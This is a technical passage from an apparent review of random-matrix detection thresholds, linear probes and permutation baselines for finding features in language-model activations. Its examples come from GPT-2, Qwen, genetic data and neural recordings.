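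A single very long activation can create an outlier by itself. In otherwise well-behaved noise, this happens when its squared length is more than 1 + 1/√γ times the typical squared length. At γ = 0.01, the activation must be about 3.3 times as long as usual. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B that Delisle and Tan tested, about 0.8% of tokens, or roughly one per 128-token passage, had activations more than 20 times the median length. One activation 20 times the usual length would give an eigenvalue of about 5σ², far above the edge of 1.21σ², and the corresponding direction would describe a single token.

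Removing the dominant component changes which features look important. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders repeatedly from different random starts and ranked the dictionary features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In the affected models, only 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 features reappeared in another run. This rose to 73% to 99.5% when they removed the dominant component before training and added it back afterwards. In Pythia-160M, the figure rose from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 49 more components did not consistently raise it further.

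However, removing one component is not enough to make the activations fit the noise model. GPT-2's top component without the first token still has about 30 times the average variance, which is 18 times the Marchenko–Pastur edge for that sample. We can't tell from the eigenvalue alone whether this component is a meaningful feature or the upper end of a very uneven bulk.

### Correlated tokens

Neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style, and attention copies information between them, so their activations are not independent. In the extreme case of exact repetition, if each activation appears ten times, 409,600 activations contain only 40,960 distinct ones, and the repeats do not change the sample covariance matrix. The correct aspect ratio is then 0.1 instead of 0.01, which raises the noise edge from 1.21σ² to 1.73σ². The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would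 produce the same amount of noise, which is 40,960 in this example.

Partial correlation has a similar effect, because it enlarges the chance covariances that widen the noise bulk. If the noise has correlation ρₖ between tokens k positions apart, the variance of these covariances grows by a factor of 1 + 2(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …), and the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + 2(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …))

If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, 0.81 between tokens two apart, and so on, the factor is 9.5. Using n_eff in the Marchenko–Pastur formula then gives an edge of 1.71σ². The exact edge is about 1.77σ², because correlation changes the shape of the bulk as well as its width. A researcher who counted tokens as independent would treat every eigenvalue above 1.21σ² as a feature.

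The effective sample size of real activations depends on the direction being measured. Projections onto a topic direction change slowly over a document, while projections onto a punctuation direction can change at every token. The simplest precaution is to take one token from each document, which restores independence but discards most of the data.

### A finite vocabulary

Repetition is unavoidable at a model's input because every occurrence of a token has the same embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer. In Seddik's model, each of V tokens has a fixed embedding equal to +μ or −μ plus Gaussian noise, and the data are weighted averages of embeddings over short random sequences. Adding sequences reduces the sampling error, but the same V noise vectors remain. With unlimited data, Seddik finds an outlier only if the spike strength exceeds δ + √δ, where δ = d/V and d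 is the embedding dimension. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, this threshold would be 0.14.

For single tokens instead of averages, the exact threshold with unlimited data is √δ, or 0.12, because the data covariance is then that of the embedding table itself, which is an ordinary sample covariance of V vectors. Seddik's formula gives a higher threshold because its derivation treats the noise as independent of whether a token belongs to the +μ or the −μ class, whereas in a finite table the average noise of the two classes differs by chance.

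This limit matters only for questions that go beyond this particular embedding table. Unlimited text is enough to determine exactly which directions vary in the table, but not whether a weak direction reflects a general difference between two kinds of words or an accident of these V vectors. The limit is also specific to embeddings. In later layers, the same token has different activations in different contexts, so the vocabulary no longer caps the number of distinct vectors.

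### Too many features

The BBP theorem allows only a few spikes, but a language model may represent more features than it has dimensions. For example, a 4,096-dimensional space could contain 40,960 independent features of equal strength, pointing in random directions. If activations consisted only of these features, with no noise, their eigenvalues would range from 0.47 to 1.73 times their average, even with unlimited data. This is exactly the Marchenko–Pastur bulk for pure noise at γ = 0.1. No eigenvalue would stand apart, and each eigenvector would be a mixture of thousands of features.

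In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) studied parameter updates during training, in windows of about ten successive updates with up to roughly a hundred million parameters. Every eigenvalue exceeded the noise threshold, so Xu called the threshold "vacuous" here and looked for gaps among the signal eigenvalues instead. The study used updates rather than activations, but the same problem would arise in any data with strong structure in every measured direction, because a test against noise couldn't rank the directions or identify which ones matter.

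### Repairs and what they require

Random matrix theory can handle unequal variances if they are known. Let t be the noise variance in a given direction, and let a spike have total variance α, larger than every t. The spike produces an eigenvalue above the bulk if

γ × (average of t²/(α − t)² over all noise directions) < 1

When all variances are equal, this condition reduces to ℓ > √γ. In the two-variance example, α must exceed 1.61, and the correct noise edge is 1.72 instead of 1.21. Seddik derives an equivalent condition for the bulk that a finite vocabulary produces.

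The condition depends on the whole distribution of noise variances. In simulations by Zhang and Wang at γ = 0.25, the excess variance needed for detection was about half the largest noise variance when all directions were equally noisy, and about 2.2 times the largest when the variances followed a power law. But Ferreira and Metz (2026), in *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model*, found cases in which more uneven noise made a spike easier to detect. They studied symmetric noise matrices rather than sample covariances, so their numbers don't carry over to activations.

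Estimating the noise variances from the same activations being tested is circular, because a covariance matrix can't distinguish a spike with total variance 2 from a noise direction with variance 2. Seddik's analysis of GPT-2's embeddings has this problem. Apart from roughly 10 to 30 outliers, the eigenvalues closely follow a predicted bulk, but the prediction uses a covariance estimated from the same embeddings. With γ = 0.015, the predicted bulk is little more than a slightly smoothed version of that covariance's spectrum, so a close match was almost guaranteed.

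Whitening instead rescales the data so that the noise has the same variance in every direction, which can reveal features that PCA would miss. Suppose that, in the two-variance example, a feature adds 0.5 to the variance of a direction whose noise variance is 0.5. The total is 1.0, well below the noise edge of 1.72, so a test of the top eigenvalue does not detect the feature. After whitening, the spike strength is 0.5/0.5 = 1, ten times the threshold of 0.1.

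Whitening requires the covariance of the noise alone. If a researcher uses the covariance of the activations, whitening also equalises the variance the feature contributes. When there are more samples than dimensions and the covariance matrix is invertible, every eigenvalue of the whitened sample covariance is exactly 1, so the eigenvalues cannot reveal the feature.

The researcher therefore needs separate reference activations in which the feature doesn't vary, such as neutral reviews in a study of sentiment, and must assume that the other variation is the same in both samples. The reference sample brings its own error. With m reference activations and γ′ = d/m below 1, the threshold becomes

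ℓ > (γ′ + √(γ + γ′ − γγ′)) / (1 − γ′)

With 40,960 reference activations in the example, the detection threshold is 0.48 instead of 0.1. The feature of strength 1 is still detectable, but one of strength 0.3 no longer is.

Whitening is often only partial. Delisle and Tan added a constant equal to one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue before rescaling. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this constant is hundreds of times the average of the other eigenvalues, so whitening shrank the dominant component but left most other directions in nearly their original proportions. This probably explains why whitening helped their sparse autoencoders about as much as removing the dominant component did. Whitening reduced the reconstruction error outside that component by 39.4%, and removal by 37.6%.

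Researchers can also estimate the noise eigenvalues by shuffling each coordinate separately, as in parallel analysis. This preserves each coordinate's variance but destroys all correlations between coordinates, including those that come from the background rather than the feature.

### How researchers have used the threshold

EigenTrack, the hallucination detector from the previous section, relies on the claim that the Marchenko–Pastur law approximates the eigenvalues of a window of activations. Ettori and colleagues support this claim by noting that layer normalisation centres and rescales activations, and by arguing that training methods keep the coordinates weakly correlated.

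Layer normalisation subtracts the average of each activation's coordinates and fixes the activation's overall size. The Marchenko–Pastur law requires the variance across tokens to be the same in every direction, which normalising each activation separately does not ensure. Normalisation does largely remove the effect of massive activations. For GPT-2 activations normalised in a similar way, however, Delisle and Tan's figures imply that the first component still holds about 3% of the variance, more than 20 times an equal share.

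The windows also violate the noise model's independence assumption. Each contains a few dozen consecutive tokens from one generated text, and EigenTrack joins the activations of several layers into one long vector. Since each transformer layer adds its output to its input, the activations of these layers contain much of the same information.

Ettori and colleagues report that EigenTrack separates hallucinated from factual answers with a score of 0.82 to 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This supports the detector but not the noise model, because a classifier trained on labelled examples can use any eigenvalue statistic that differs between the two groups. The noise interpretation is also hard to reconcile with the finding that hallucinated text had eigenvalues closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law but more variance in its leading directions, which would indicate more structure in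 a spiked model. The paper doesn't report how often feature-free data with realistic variances and correlations would produce an eigenvalue above the edge.

The compression method in Ettori's thesis fits a Marchenko–Pastur law to a layer's activations, keeps only the directions above the edge, and retrains the smaller network to imitate the larger one. On three language tasks, it removed about 81% of BERT-base's parameters while average accuracy rose by 1.8%. The kept directions are therefore sufficient for these tasks after retraining, but some may not be features, and the discarded directions may not be noise. In *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, Ettori (2026) calls the outlier eigenvalues "carriers of causal information", but an eigenvalue measures only variance.

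The method also treats the noise variance as an adjustable setting, initialised at a chosen quantile of the observed eigenvalues. A higher quantile raises the edge and removes more directions. Ettori finds the best balance of accuracy and compression near the median. This is a reasonable way to compress a network, but it is not a test with a known false-alarm rate, and the thesis summary does not report a measured rate.

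## Why labels lower the threshold for linear probes

The threshold ℓ = √γ applies when a researcher has activations but no labels. A linear probe also uses labels, so it can find much weaker features. In the film-review example from the first section, with 1,024 reviews in 4,096 dimensions, the spike strength is 1 and the threshold is 2. PCA therefore returns a direction unrelated to sentiment, yet the mean-difference direction classified 67% of new reviews correctly.

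### Two clusters, with and without labels

Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, analyse a general version of this example. Activation j is

xⱼ = vⱼU + σzⱼ

where vⱼ is the label (+1 or −1), U is a vector of length one in an unknown direction, and zⱼ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The spike strength is ℓ = 1/σ². They write α for n/d, the inverse of γ. Without labels, the top eigenvector finds U only if σ² < √α, which is the condition ℓ > √γ in other symbols.

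With labels, the researcher can multiply each activation by its label. Each product is U plus noise, and U has the same sign each time, so averaging the products keeps U and shrinks the noise. Without labels, the signs are unknown and averaging the activations cancels U out. The researcher then has to use PCA to separate the extra variance along U from the chance variance in every other direction.

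The averaged vector is U plus noise of variance σ²/n in each coordinate. The noise has a total squared length of about σ²d/n, or γ/ℓ, so the overlap with U is

1/(1 + γ/ℓ)

and the error rate on new examples is

1 − Φ(√α / (σ√(α + σ²)))

For the film reviews, these formulas give the same overlap of 0.2 and accuracy of 67% as the first section. A researcher who knew U would reach an accuracy of Φ(1/σ), which is the 84% given there. Lelarge and Miolane prove that no method does better than the averaged vector in the high-dimensional limit, so a logistic probe can at best match the mean difference in this model.

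Neither formula has a transition. The overlap falls smoothly as the feature weakens and reaches zero only when ℓ = 0. The overlap for PCA is the same expression multiplied by 1 − γ/ℓ², which falls to zero at the threshold. Labels remove this factor, which raises the overlap from 0.24 to 0.43 for a spike of strength ℓ = 3 at γ = 4.

Lelarge and Miolane also work out how much unlabelled examples help when only some labels are available. Below the threshold they help little, even when the labels already give a rough idea of the direction. If a fifth of the 1,024 reviews have labels, those reviews alone give an accuracy of 58.6%, and adding the other 819 without labels raises the best possible accuracy only to 59.5%. With ℓ = 3, which is above the threshold, the same addition raises accuracy from 73% to 84%, close to the 87% that a full set of labels would allow.

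### The detection limit with labels

Even without a transition, finite data limits how weak a feature a researcher can detect. This limit follows from the squared length of the averaged vector.

If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the averaged vector is pure noise. Its squared length is a sum of d independent squares, with mean σ²d/n and standard deviation σ²√(2d)/n. A real feature adds 1, the squared length of U. For the feature to stand z standard deviations above the noise,

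ℓ = 1/σ² > z√(2d)/n

At z = 3, labels lower the detection threshold for the film reviews from 2 to 0.27. The feature has ℓ = 1, which is more than 11 standard deviations above the noise.

The labelled limit is z√(2/n) times the unlabelled one. As d and n grow in proportion, the unlabelled threshold stays constant while the labelled limit goes to zero, which is why no transition appears in the high-dimensional formulas.

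Labels reduce the data needed for detection far more than the data needed for an accurate direction. For a feature of strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the formulas require these sample sizes:

| Goal | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (z = 3 with labels, ℓ = √γ without) | 272 | 4,096 |
| Overlap of 0.5 | 4,096 | 12,288 |
| Overlap of 0.9 | 36,864 | 77,824 |

With 272 labelled reviews, the researcher can barely detect that sentiment is present, and about 94% of the squared length of the estimated direction is noise.

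The test needs an accurate value of σ² because it subtracts the squared length that noise alone would produce. Without this subtraction, noise can look like a large difference between the classes. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) simulated 300 labelled examples in 768 dimensions with no difference between the classes. The plain estimate of the distance between the class averages, in units of the noise, was 3.24. Noise alone should produce about √(768 × 2/150) ≈ 3.2, but a true distance of 3.24 would mean an almost perfect probe. Estimating the difference separately on two halves of the data and multiplying the two estimates reduced the figure to 0.50, because independent noise mostly cancels in the product. Averaging such products over all pairs of different examples has the same detection limit as the squared length and requires no subtraction.

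Labels also protect against some failures of the noise model. In the previous section's two-variance example, half of the noise directions looked like features. This doesn't happen in the labelled test, because a noisy direction has no consistent relationship with the labels. The unequal variances raise the standard deviation of the squared length by only 12%.

A dominant component is more harmful. In GPT-2, one component holds 96.7% of the variance across all tokens. If the other directions are equally noisy, its chance fluctuations would be about 800 times those of all the others together. The test would miss most features unless the researcher first removed or rescaled the component. Labels don't help with repeated samples either, since n should still count only distinct samples.

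### Held-out accuracy as a test

Most researchers train a probe on some of the examples and check whether its accuracy on the rest beats guessing, rather than measuring squared lengths. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) asked how much power this indirect test loses. Learning a classifier seems harder than deciding whether two groups differ, so one might expect it to need far more data.

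They first give the greatest power that any test can guarantee against a difference of a given size. For weak features, in the notation used here, this power is Φ(nℓ/√(2d) − z), where z is the cut-off. This matches the squared-length limit, so no other test can improve on it without further information about the direction. They then show that held-out accuracy has the same dependence on d, n and ℓ and loses only a constant factor. Detecting a difference by accuracy therefore also takes a number of examples proportional to √d, whereas estimating the direction accurately takes a number proportional to d.

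A feature must be about 1.8 times (√π) as strong for the accuracy test to do as well as the best test. Their derivation implies a factor of about 2.5 because it gives the held-out error a variance of 1/(2n), but the variance with n test examples is 1/(4n).

Training a probe on 512 film reviews and testing it on another 512 gives an expected accuracy of 63%, nearly 6 standard errors above chance. This is about half the 11 standard deviations of the direct test, but it is still very strong evidence for a feature that PCA can't detect.

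These results assume the researcher knows the noise covariance. Having to estimate it can remove the advantage of having labels. Hotelling's test, a standard way to compare two averages, rescales the difference by the inverse of the estimated covariance. Ramdas and colleagues cite a proof that the test's power can fall to its false-alarm rate when d is slightly below n, because the inverse is then extremely unreliable. Leaving the covariance out of the test restores its power. So a probe that whitens its inputs may miss a feature that the plain mean difference would find.

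The labelled limit also helps interpret a failed probe. Hai and Li probed six language models for gender, race, religion and age, using sentences that mentioned the attribute and neutral sentences with random labels. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When every sentence mentioned the attribute, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. With 300 sentences, of which only 30% mentioned it, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73. They calculate that with 300 sentences, no probe can be expected to beat chance if fewer than about 5% to 6% of them mention the attribute, so a null result there is not evidence about the model. This minimum is optimistic because the calculation assumes the best direction is already known, and therefore doesn't depend on d. In their simulations, trained probes needed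 a share 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum.

### Probes with many outputs

When a probe predicts k properties at once, such as dozens of grammatical categories, the averaged vector becomes a d × k matrix, the label–activation cross-covariance. Each column comes from multiplying the activations by one output and averaging over examples. A feature related to some combination of the outputs adds a spike to this matrix, and the largest singular value has the same role as the largest eigenvalue in PCA.

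Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, give the threshold for such matrices. Their noise is in the outputs rather than the activations, but the matrix has the same form either way. If the outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the spike separates from the noise when

ℓ > √(kd)/n

and the overlap between the estimated and true activation directions is then

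(1 − kd/(n²ℓ²)) / (1 + γ/ℓ)

With one output, the threshold is √d/n, which scales with d and n in the same way as the limit z√(2d)/n from the squared length. The constants differ because the theorem assumes that k and d are both large. A matrix with a single column has only one singular value, with no bulk of others to separate it from, so the researcher has to choose z.

More outputs make detection harder, since noise has more combinations in which to produce a large value by chance. For 1,024 examples in 4,096 dimensions:

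| Outputs | Threshold for ℓ | Overlap at ℓ = 1 | Overlap at ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 256 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 0 | 0.24 |

The last row is identical to PCA. It is the limiting case in which the probe has as many uncorrelated outputs as examples, so the labels only give each example a separate name. The cross-covariance is then a rotated copy of the data with the same singular values, and the labels carry no information.

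The threshold assumes a search over all combinations of outputs. A researcher interested in only one output can test its column alone and use the much lower limit for k = 1, with a correction if they run several tests. Ersoy and colleagues also caution that zero overlap means only that the singular vectors are uninformative, and that another estimator might still succeed.

Sometimes the outputs are also noisy, high-dimensional measurements, as when a researcher looks for a signal that the activations of two networks share. In *Better Together*, Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2025) study a shared signal with variance a² in one data set and b² in the other. When the second data set has far more dimensions than the first, the cross-covariance reveals the signal if the product ab exceeds a threshold, so a strong signal in one can compensate for a weak signal in the other. In one simulation with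 100 samples, the two data sets had 100 and 2,000 dimensions. PCA could not find the signal in the larger one at any value of a, but the cross-covariance found it there once a was large enough. *Better Together* derives the threshold in a simplified model and confirms the pattern by simulation in a more realistic one.

### Features confined to a few coordinates

The results so far treat every direction as equally likely. A feature may instead be sparse, meaning that U is nonzero in only a few coordinates. *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems* (Jin, Ke and Wang, 2015) studies this case in the two-cluster model without labels, when there are many more dimensions than samples. The feature shifts s of the d coordinates by τ each, in units of the noise, so ℓ = sτ². The paper's phase diagrams plot the rarity of useful coordinates against their individual strength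 and show where success becomes possible.

Up to logarithmic factors, the best of the efficient methods analysed for finding the useful coordinates depends on how many there are. If there are more than about √d, PCA is the natural choice over much of the range and has its usual threshold. If there are fewer, it is better to keep only the coordinates with unusually high variance, which works when τ² is greater than about 1/√n, however few useful coordinates there are.

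If the whole feature lies in 4 coordinates in the film-review example, where √d is 64, each of them has a variance of 1.25 instead of 1, which is 5.7 standard errors above the noise. The largest of 4,096 pure-noise variances is usually less than 4 standard errors above 1, so the feature can be detected without labels at half the PCA threshold. If the same feature is spread over 16 coordinates, it raises each variance by only 1.4 standard errors, which is too little to distinguish those coordinates from the rest.

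Labels also help here because they let the researcher compare averages instead of variances. Each of the 16 coordinates then lies 8 standard errors from zero. In general, τ² has to exceed roughly (2 ln d)/n when labels are available, and this threshold falls much faster than 1/√n as n grows.

The phase diagrams also separate what is possible in principle from what a computer can do in reasonable time. If the feature occupies at least n coordinates, an exhaustive search over sets of coordinates could find them without labels at a τ² of about 1/n, which is nearly the limit with labels. But there are far too many sets to search, and over part of this range no known efficient method comes close to that limit. In that part, labels help mainly by making the search unnecessary.

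Jin and colleagues tried selection followed by PCA on gene-expression data from 72 leukaemia patients with two types of the disease. The method put 11 patients in the wrong group when it used almost all of the 3,571 genes, but only one when it used about 1,800 to 2,500 selected genes. They found this range by comparing the results with the true diagnoses, so a researcher without labels might not have chosen it. On language-model activations, selection by variance would also tend to pick the coordinates with massive activations first, whether or not they are related to the feature.

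### The Spectral Identifiability Principle

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a spectral criterion specifically for probes. It starts from the matrix

Γ = E[hhᵀ]

where h is an activation. The top k eigenvectors of Γ define what Huang calls the task subspace, and the eigengap is the difference between the kth eigenvalue and the next. Let Δ be the estimation error, measured as the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the sample version of Γ and Γ itself. The theorem bounds the sine of the angle between the estimated and true subspaces by Δ/gap. If few activations lie close to the decision boundary, it also bounds how often a probe on the estimated subspace disagrees with the best probe on the true one. The resulting rule, the Spectral Identifiability Principle, is that a probe is stable if Δ is smaller than the eigengap.

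The bound on the angle is missing a factor of 2. Suppose the true eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and noise changes the estimates for the same two directions to 0.4 and 0.6. Then Δ is 0.6 and the gap is 1, so the probe counts as stable under the rule, but the top eigenvector has switched to the wrong direction. The rule is safe only if Δ is less than half the gap.

Even the published version is very strict. In the spiked model with γ = 4 and σ² = 1, the noise eigenvalues reach 9 although their true value is 1, so Δ is at least 8. A spike satisfies the rule only if its strength exceeds 8, whereas PCA begins to recover it at 2. Huang's stated sample requirement is less mild than its logarithmic growth with d suggests, because it assumes that activations have bounded length and leaves the bound in the constants, while the squared length of the noise grows in proportion to d. Huang says the condition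 is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it is weak evidence against a probe.

The more basic problem is that Γ contains no labels. If a researcher shuffles the sentiment labels, the probe drops to chance, but Γ, the gap and Δ all stay the same, and so does the conclusion drawn from them. The theorem still holds because it compares the probe with the best linear probe inside the chosen subspace, but this makes it less useful. If that subspace has nothing to do with sentiment, the best probe in it performs at chance, and the theorem can show only that the subspace is stable.

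For two equally common classes with average activations m + U and m − U, the covariance matrix is UUᵀ + σ²I, which includes the class difference. Huang argues that Γ, unlike a covariance matrix, keeps the structure related to the labels because it doesn't subtract the average activation, but here Γ adds only mmᵀ, the contribution of the overall average. When that average is large, it can provide the top eigenvector and a wide eigengap for any task.

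The criterion therefore needs the task direction to be among the directions of highest variance. Huang's experiments use simulated Gaussian and heavy-tailed data with 100 to 1,000 samples, so they don't test this on a real network. The measured angles stayed within the bound, and the probe's errors changed sharply at about 500 samples, where Δ approached the eigengap. That number depends on the simulated eigengap and isn't a general sample size for probes. With heavy tails, clipping extreme values helped most at a quantile between 0.51 and 0.53, but the recommended procedure for real networks searches only between 0.80 and 0.98.

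Hai and Li tested on real activations whether the unlabelled covariance predicts how well a probe will do. Their index is the amount by which the largest eigenvalue exceeds the average eigenvalue, as a share of the total variance. In theory, it should predict probe performance if the noise is equal in all directions. Across their 24 combinations of model and attribute, its rank correlation with probe performance ranged from −0.34 to 0.36, depending on the share of marked sentences. The distance between the class averages, estimated with labels on separate halves of the data, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with probe performance when 30% of sentences were marked. According to Hai and Li, the index failed because some directions have high variance but no connection with the attribute.

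### The unlabelled threshold in a probing study

A probe can succeed on a feature whose strength is far below √γ, so the absence of an outlier in the activation spectrum is no reason to doubt the probe. An outlier is evidence for the probe only if the labels are related to the outlier's direction.

The unlabelled threshold does matter when a researcher uses PCA to shrink the activations before training the probe. With the film reviews, the top 50 components together contain less than a tenth of the squared length of the true sentiment direction. PCA discards the rest, so any linear probe on those components could reach at most about 62% accuracy on new reviews, however many labels it had, compared with 67% for the mean difference in all 4,096 dimensions.

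For an ordinary probe, the appropriate spectral baseline is the cross-covariance limit. It gives the weakest class difference detectable from a given number of labelled examples, which is most useful for planning a study or interpreting a null result. A positive result rules out only sampling noise, which label shuffling can also rule out. The reasoning-type probe of Sahoo and colleagues would easily pass this test, although it may only have learned to tell the datasets apart.

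## Permutation baselines and how they relate to the threshold

A researcher who doesn't trust a formula for the noise can shuffle the data and rerun the method. Each way of shuffling removes one kind of structure and keeps the rest, so each tests a different null hypothesis:

| What the researcher does | What this removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles each coordinate separately | Correlations between coordinates, and between neighbouring tokens | Each coordinate's values |
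| Shifts each coordinate along the text by a random amount | Correlations between coordinates | Each coordinate's values and their order |
| Shuffles the labels | The link between labels and activations | The activations, and how common each label is |
| Shuffles the labels within groups, such as topics | The link within each group | The activations, and how common each label is in each group |
| Gives each word a fixed random label (a control task) | The meaning of the labels | A link between labels and word identity |

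### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis is the permutation counterpart of the PCA threshold. The psychologist John Horn introduced it in 1965, using simulated noise, and a version from 1992 replaced the simulations with shuffles. Dobriban and Owen (2019), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, give the steps:

1. Put the centred activations in a table with n rows and d columns, and compute its singular values. Their squares, divided by n, are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix.
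2. Shuffle each column separately, so that every row mixes values from many different tokens. Compute the singular values again, and repeat this for, say, 19 shuffles.
3. Keep the first component if its singular value is larger than the top singular value of every shuffled table.
4. Compare the second singular value with the second ones from the shuffled tables, then the third with the third, and stop at the first failure.

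With 19 shuffles, pure noise passes the first comparison one time in 20, which gives a 5% false-alarm rate.

The method had little theory behind it for decades. Dobriban (2019), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, supplied a proof that starts by writing the table as signal plus noise. If the noise coordinates are independent, shuffling the entries within each column doesn't change the noise distribution, but it does change the signal's structure. Before shuffling, every row of the signal is a multiple of the same direction u, so all its variance is in one large singular value. After shuffling, the rows no longer share a direction, and the variance spreads over many small singular values. The top singular value of the shuffled table is therefore close to that of the noise alone.

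Dobriban proves that in large samples, parallel analysis selects every component that lies above the noise edge by a fixed margin and none that lies below it by a fixed margin. In a spiked model with equal noise, it finds every spike with ℓ > √γ, and the researcher needs neither σ² nor the Marchenko–Pastur law. (Dobriban's corollary states the critical value √γ for θ, the singular value of the signal. Since θ² corresponds to ℓ, the critical value of θ should be γ^(1/4).)

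The theorem doesn't cover weaker spikes, whose top eigenvalue lies at the edge. For these spikes, parallel analysis selects a component at roughly its false-alarm rate. Dobriban's simulations used a single shuffle, and the method often kept a component when there was almost no signal, because the value from the real data was about as likely to be above the value from the shuffled data as below it.

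### When shuffling coordinates gives the wrong edge

The proof requires independent noise coordinates, so the result depends on the choice of axes. In the earlier example, half of the noise directions have variance 0.5 and half have variance 1.5, with γ = 0.01. If these directions are the coordinates themselves, shuffling preserves their variances and gives the correct edge of 1.72. If the same data are rotated at random, the eigenvalues don't change, but every coordinate becomes a mixture with a variance of about 1. Shuffling then gives an edge of 1.21, and parallel analysis reports 2,048 features that don't exist, as the simple formula did. The same error could occur in a language model, because its noise may not line up with its neurons.

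The theorem also requires that d is not small relative to n. Shuffling preserves each coordinate's full variance, including the part that comes from features, so the shuffled noise is too strong. A spike spread evenly over all coordinates adds ℓ/d to each one's variance, which matters when d is tiny. In Dobriban's simulations, the method found a strong factor almost without error in 1,000 dimensions but not in 3. The effect is negligible for a single moderate feature in 4,096 dimensions.

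With very large samples, however, many features together can raise the shuffled edge enough to matter. For example, with 41 million activations in 4,096 dimensions, √γ is 0.01. If strong features together add 10% to the variance of every coordinate, the shuffled edge rises by 10%, and a weak feature needs a strength of about 0.12 to exceed it.

Finally, each feature must be spread over more than a few coordinates. If a feature lies along a single neuron, shuffling has no correlation to destroy, so the shuffled table has the same large singular value as the real one. Parallel analysis then cannot find the feature, however strong it is. A modest spread is enough, though. In Dobriban's simulation with 300 coordinates, the method worked once the factor involved about six.

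### How a dominant factor hides the others

A strong factor can make weaker ones undetectable, because shuffling turns the strong factor's variance into noise. Dobriban calls this shadowing. In a simulation with 500 samples in 300 dimensions, parallel analysis found both of two factors when the larger factor's signal singular value was up to about four times the smaller's. When the ratio was above about six, it consistently found only the larger factor.

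Massive activations in language models can make this much worse. The variance along GPT-2's first component is about 22,500 times the average of the other 767 directions. With 76,800 activations, the shuffled edge would be about 37 times that average if the first component were spread evenly over all coordinates. If it were concentrated equally in two coordinates, each would keep a variance of about 11,000 times that average after shuffling. The second real component would have to exceed this value, so parallel analysis would keep only the first.

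First dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation fixes the two-coordinate case, because all coordinates then have equal variance. It doesn't help if the dominant component is spread across the coordinates, because that component would still supply most of the variance of every coordinate, and the other features would shrink along with the noise.

Dobriban and Owen propose three changes. The first is to replace the shuffling with a direct calculation of the noise edge from the measured variance of each coordinate, using the version of the Marchenko–Pastur law for unequal variances. In their simulations, this method, called deterministic parallel analysis, gave nearly the same answers as 19 shuffles, and it ran 10 to 15 times as fast as a version with 20 shuffles. Researchers can also add a safety margin, such as requiring a singular value 5% above the edge. But the measured variances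 still include the dominant factor, so shadowing remains.

The second change, deflation, addresses shadowing. After accepting a component, the researcher subtracts it from the data, recomputes the edge and tests the next component. Delisle and Tan did something similar when they removed the dominant component before training sparse autoencoders. The danger is a cascade in which every subtraction lowers the edge and lets another component pass.

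The third change prevents the cascade by stopping unless the estimated component is accurate enough that subtracting it reduces the error. With equal noise and γ = 1, this requires ℓ > 3, whereas detection requires only ℓ > 1. When ℓ > 3, the overlap is at least two-thirds.

### The formula and shuffling on the same data

Dobriban and Owen compared all these methods on genetic data from 1,043 people in 51 populations, at 9,730 positions on chromosome 22. They standardised each position, so the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur edge applied.

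| Method | Factors selected |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis, 20 shuffles | 212 |
| Marchenko–Pastur edge | 122 |
| Edge with deflation | 1,042 |
| Edge with deflation and the accuracy requirement | 4 |

Shuffling and the formula disagree here mainly because they treat later components differently. The formula compares every component with the edge, while parallel analysis compares the 200th real singular value with the 200th shuffled one, which lies inside the bulk. The two cut-offs are close together, but many singular values lie between them. Deflation alone failed completely because it returned 1,042 factors, the most the data could have.

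The true number of factors in these data is unknown. Dobriban and Owen plotted the components and saw clear clusters of people in about the first eight, with much less structure after that. They conclude that 122 and 212 are both too many factors to estimate well, even if that many exist. Neighbouring positions on a chromosome also tend to be inherited together, which violates both methods' assumption that the noise coordinates are independent.

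Neuroscientists have the same choice when they look for cell assemblies, which are groups of neurons that tend to fire together. Here neurons correspond to coordinates and time bins to samples. *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis* (Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez et al., 2011) used the Marchenko–Pastur edge instead of slow shuffling methods. In simulations of independent neurons, nearly all eigenvalues stayed within the predicted bounds as long as there were more time bins than neurons. With fewer bins, some eigenvalues are zero and fall below the lower bound, so this condition may not matter for a test that uses only the upper edge. The formula is still used, for instance in *REM sleep prefrontal high-frequency oscillation chains mediate distinct cortical–hippocampal reactivation patterns*, which applies it to 20-millisecond bins.

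Real recordings are not independent from one moment to the next. In *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data*, Mölter, Avitan and Goodhill (2018) compared the formula with circular shifts, which move each neuron's recording by a random amount and wrap the end to the beginning. As *Connecting the dots in the zona incerta* explains, the shifts preserve each neuron's firing rate and pattern over time and destroy only the coordination between neurons.

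Mölter and colleagues recorded 160 neurons in a zebrafish while showing it 11 different spots of light, and expected to find between 8 and 11 assemblies. The Promax method found 16 with the Marchenko–Pastur edge and 5 with circular shifts. The two versions differed only in their baseline, so that choice more than tripled the count. A second method found 2 assemblies with the Marchenko–Pastur edge and 5 with circular shifts, but the Marchenko–Pastur version also included an extra statistical filter, which may explain part of the difference.

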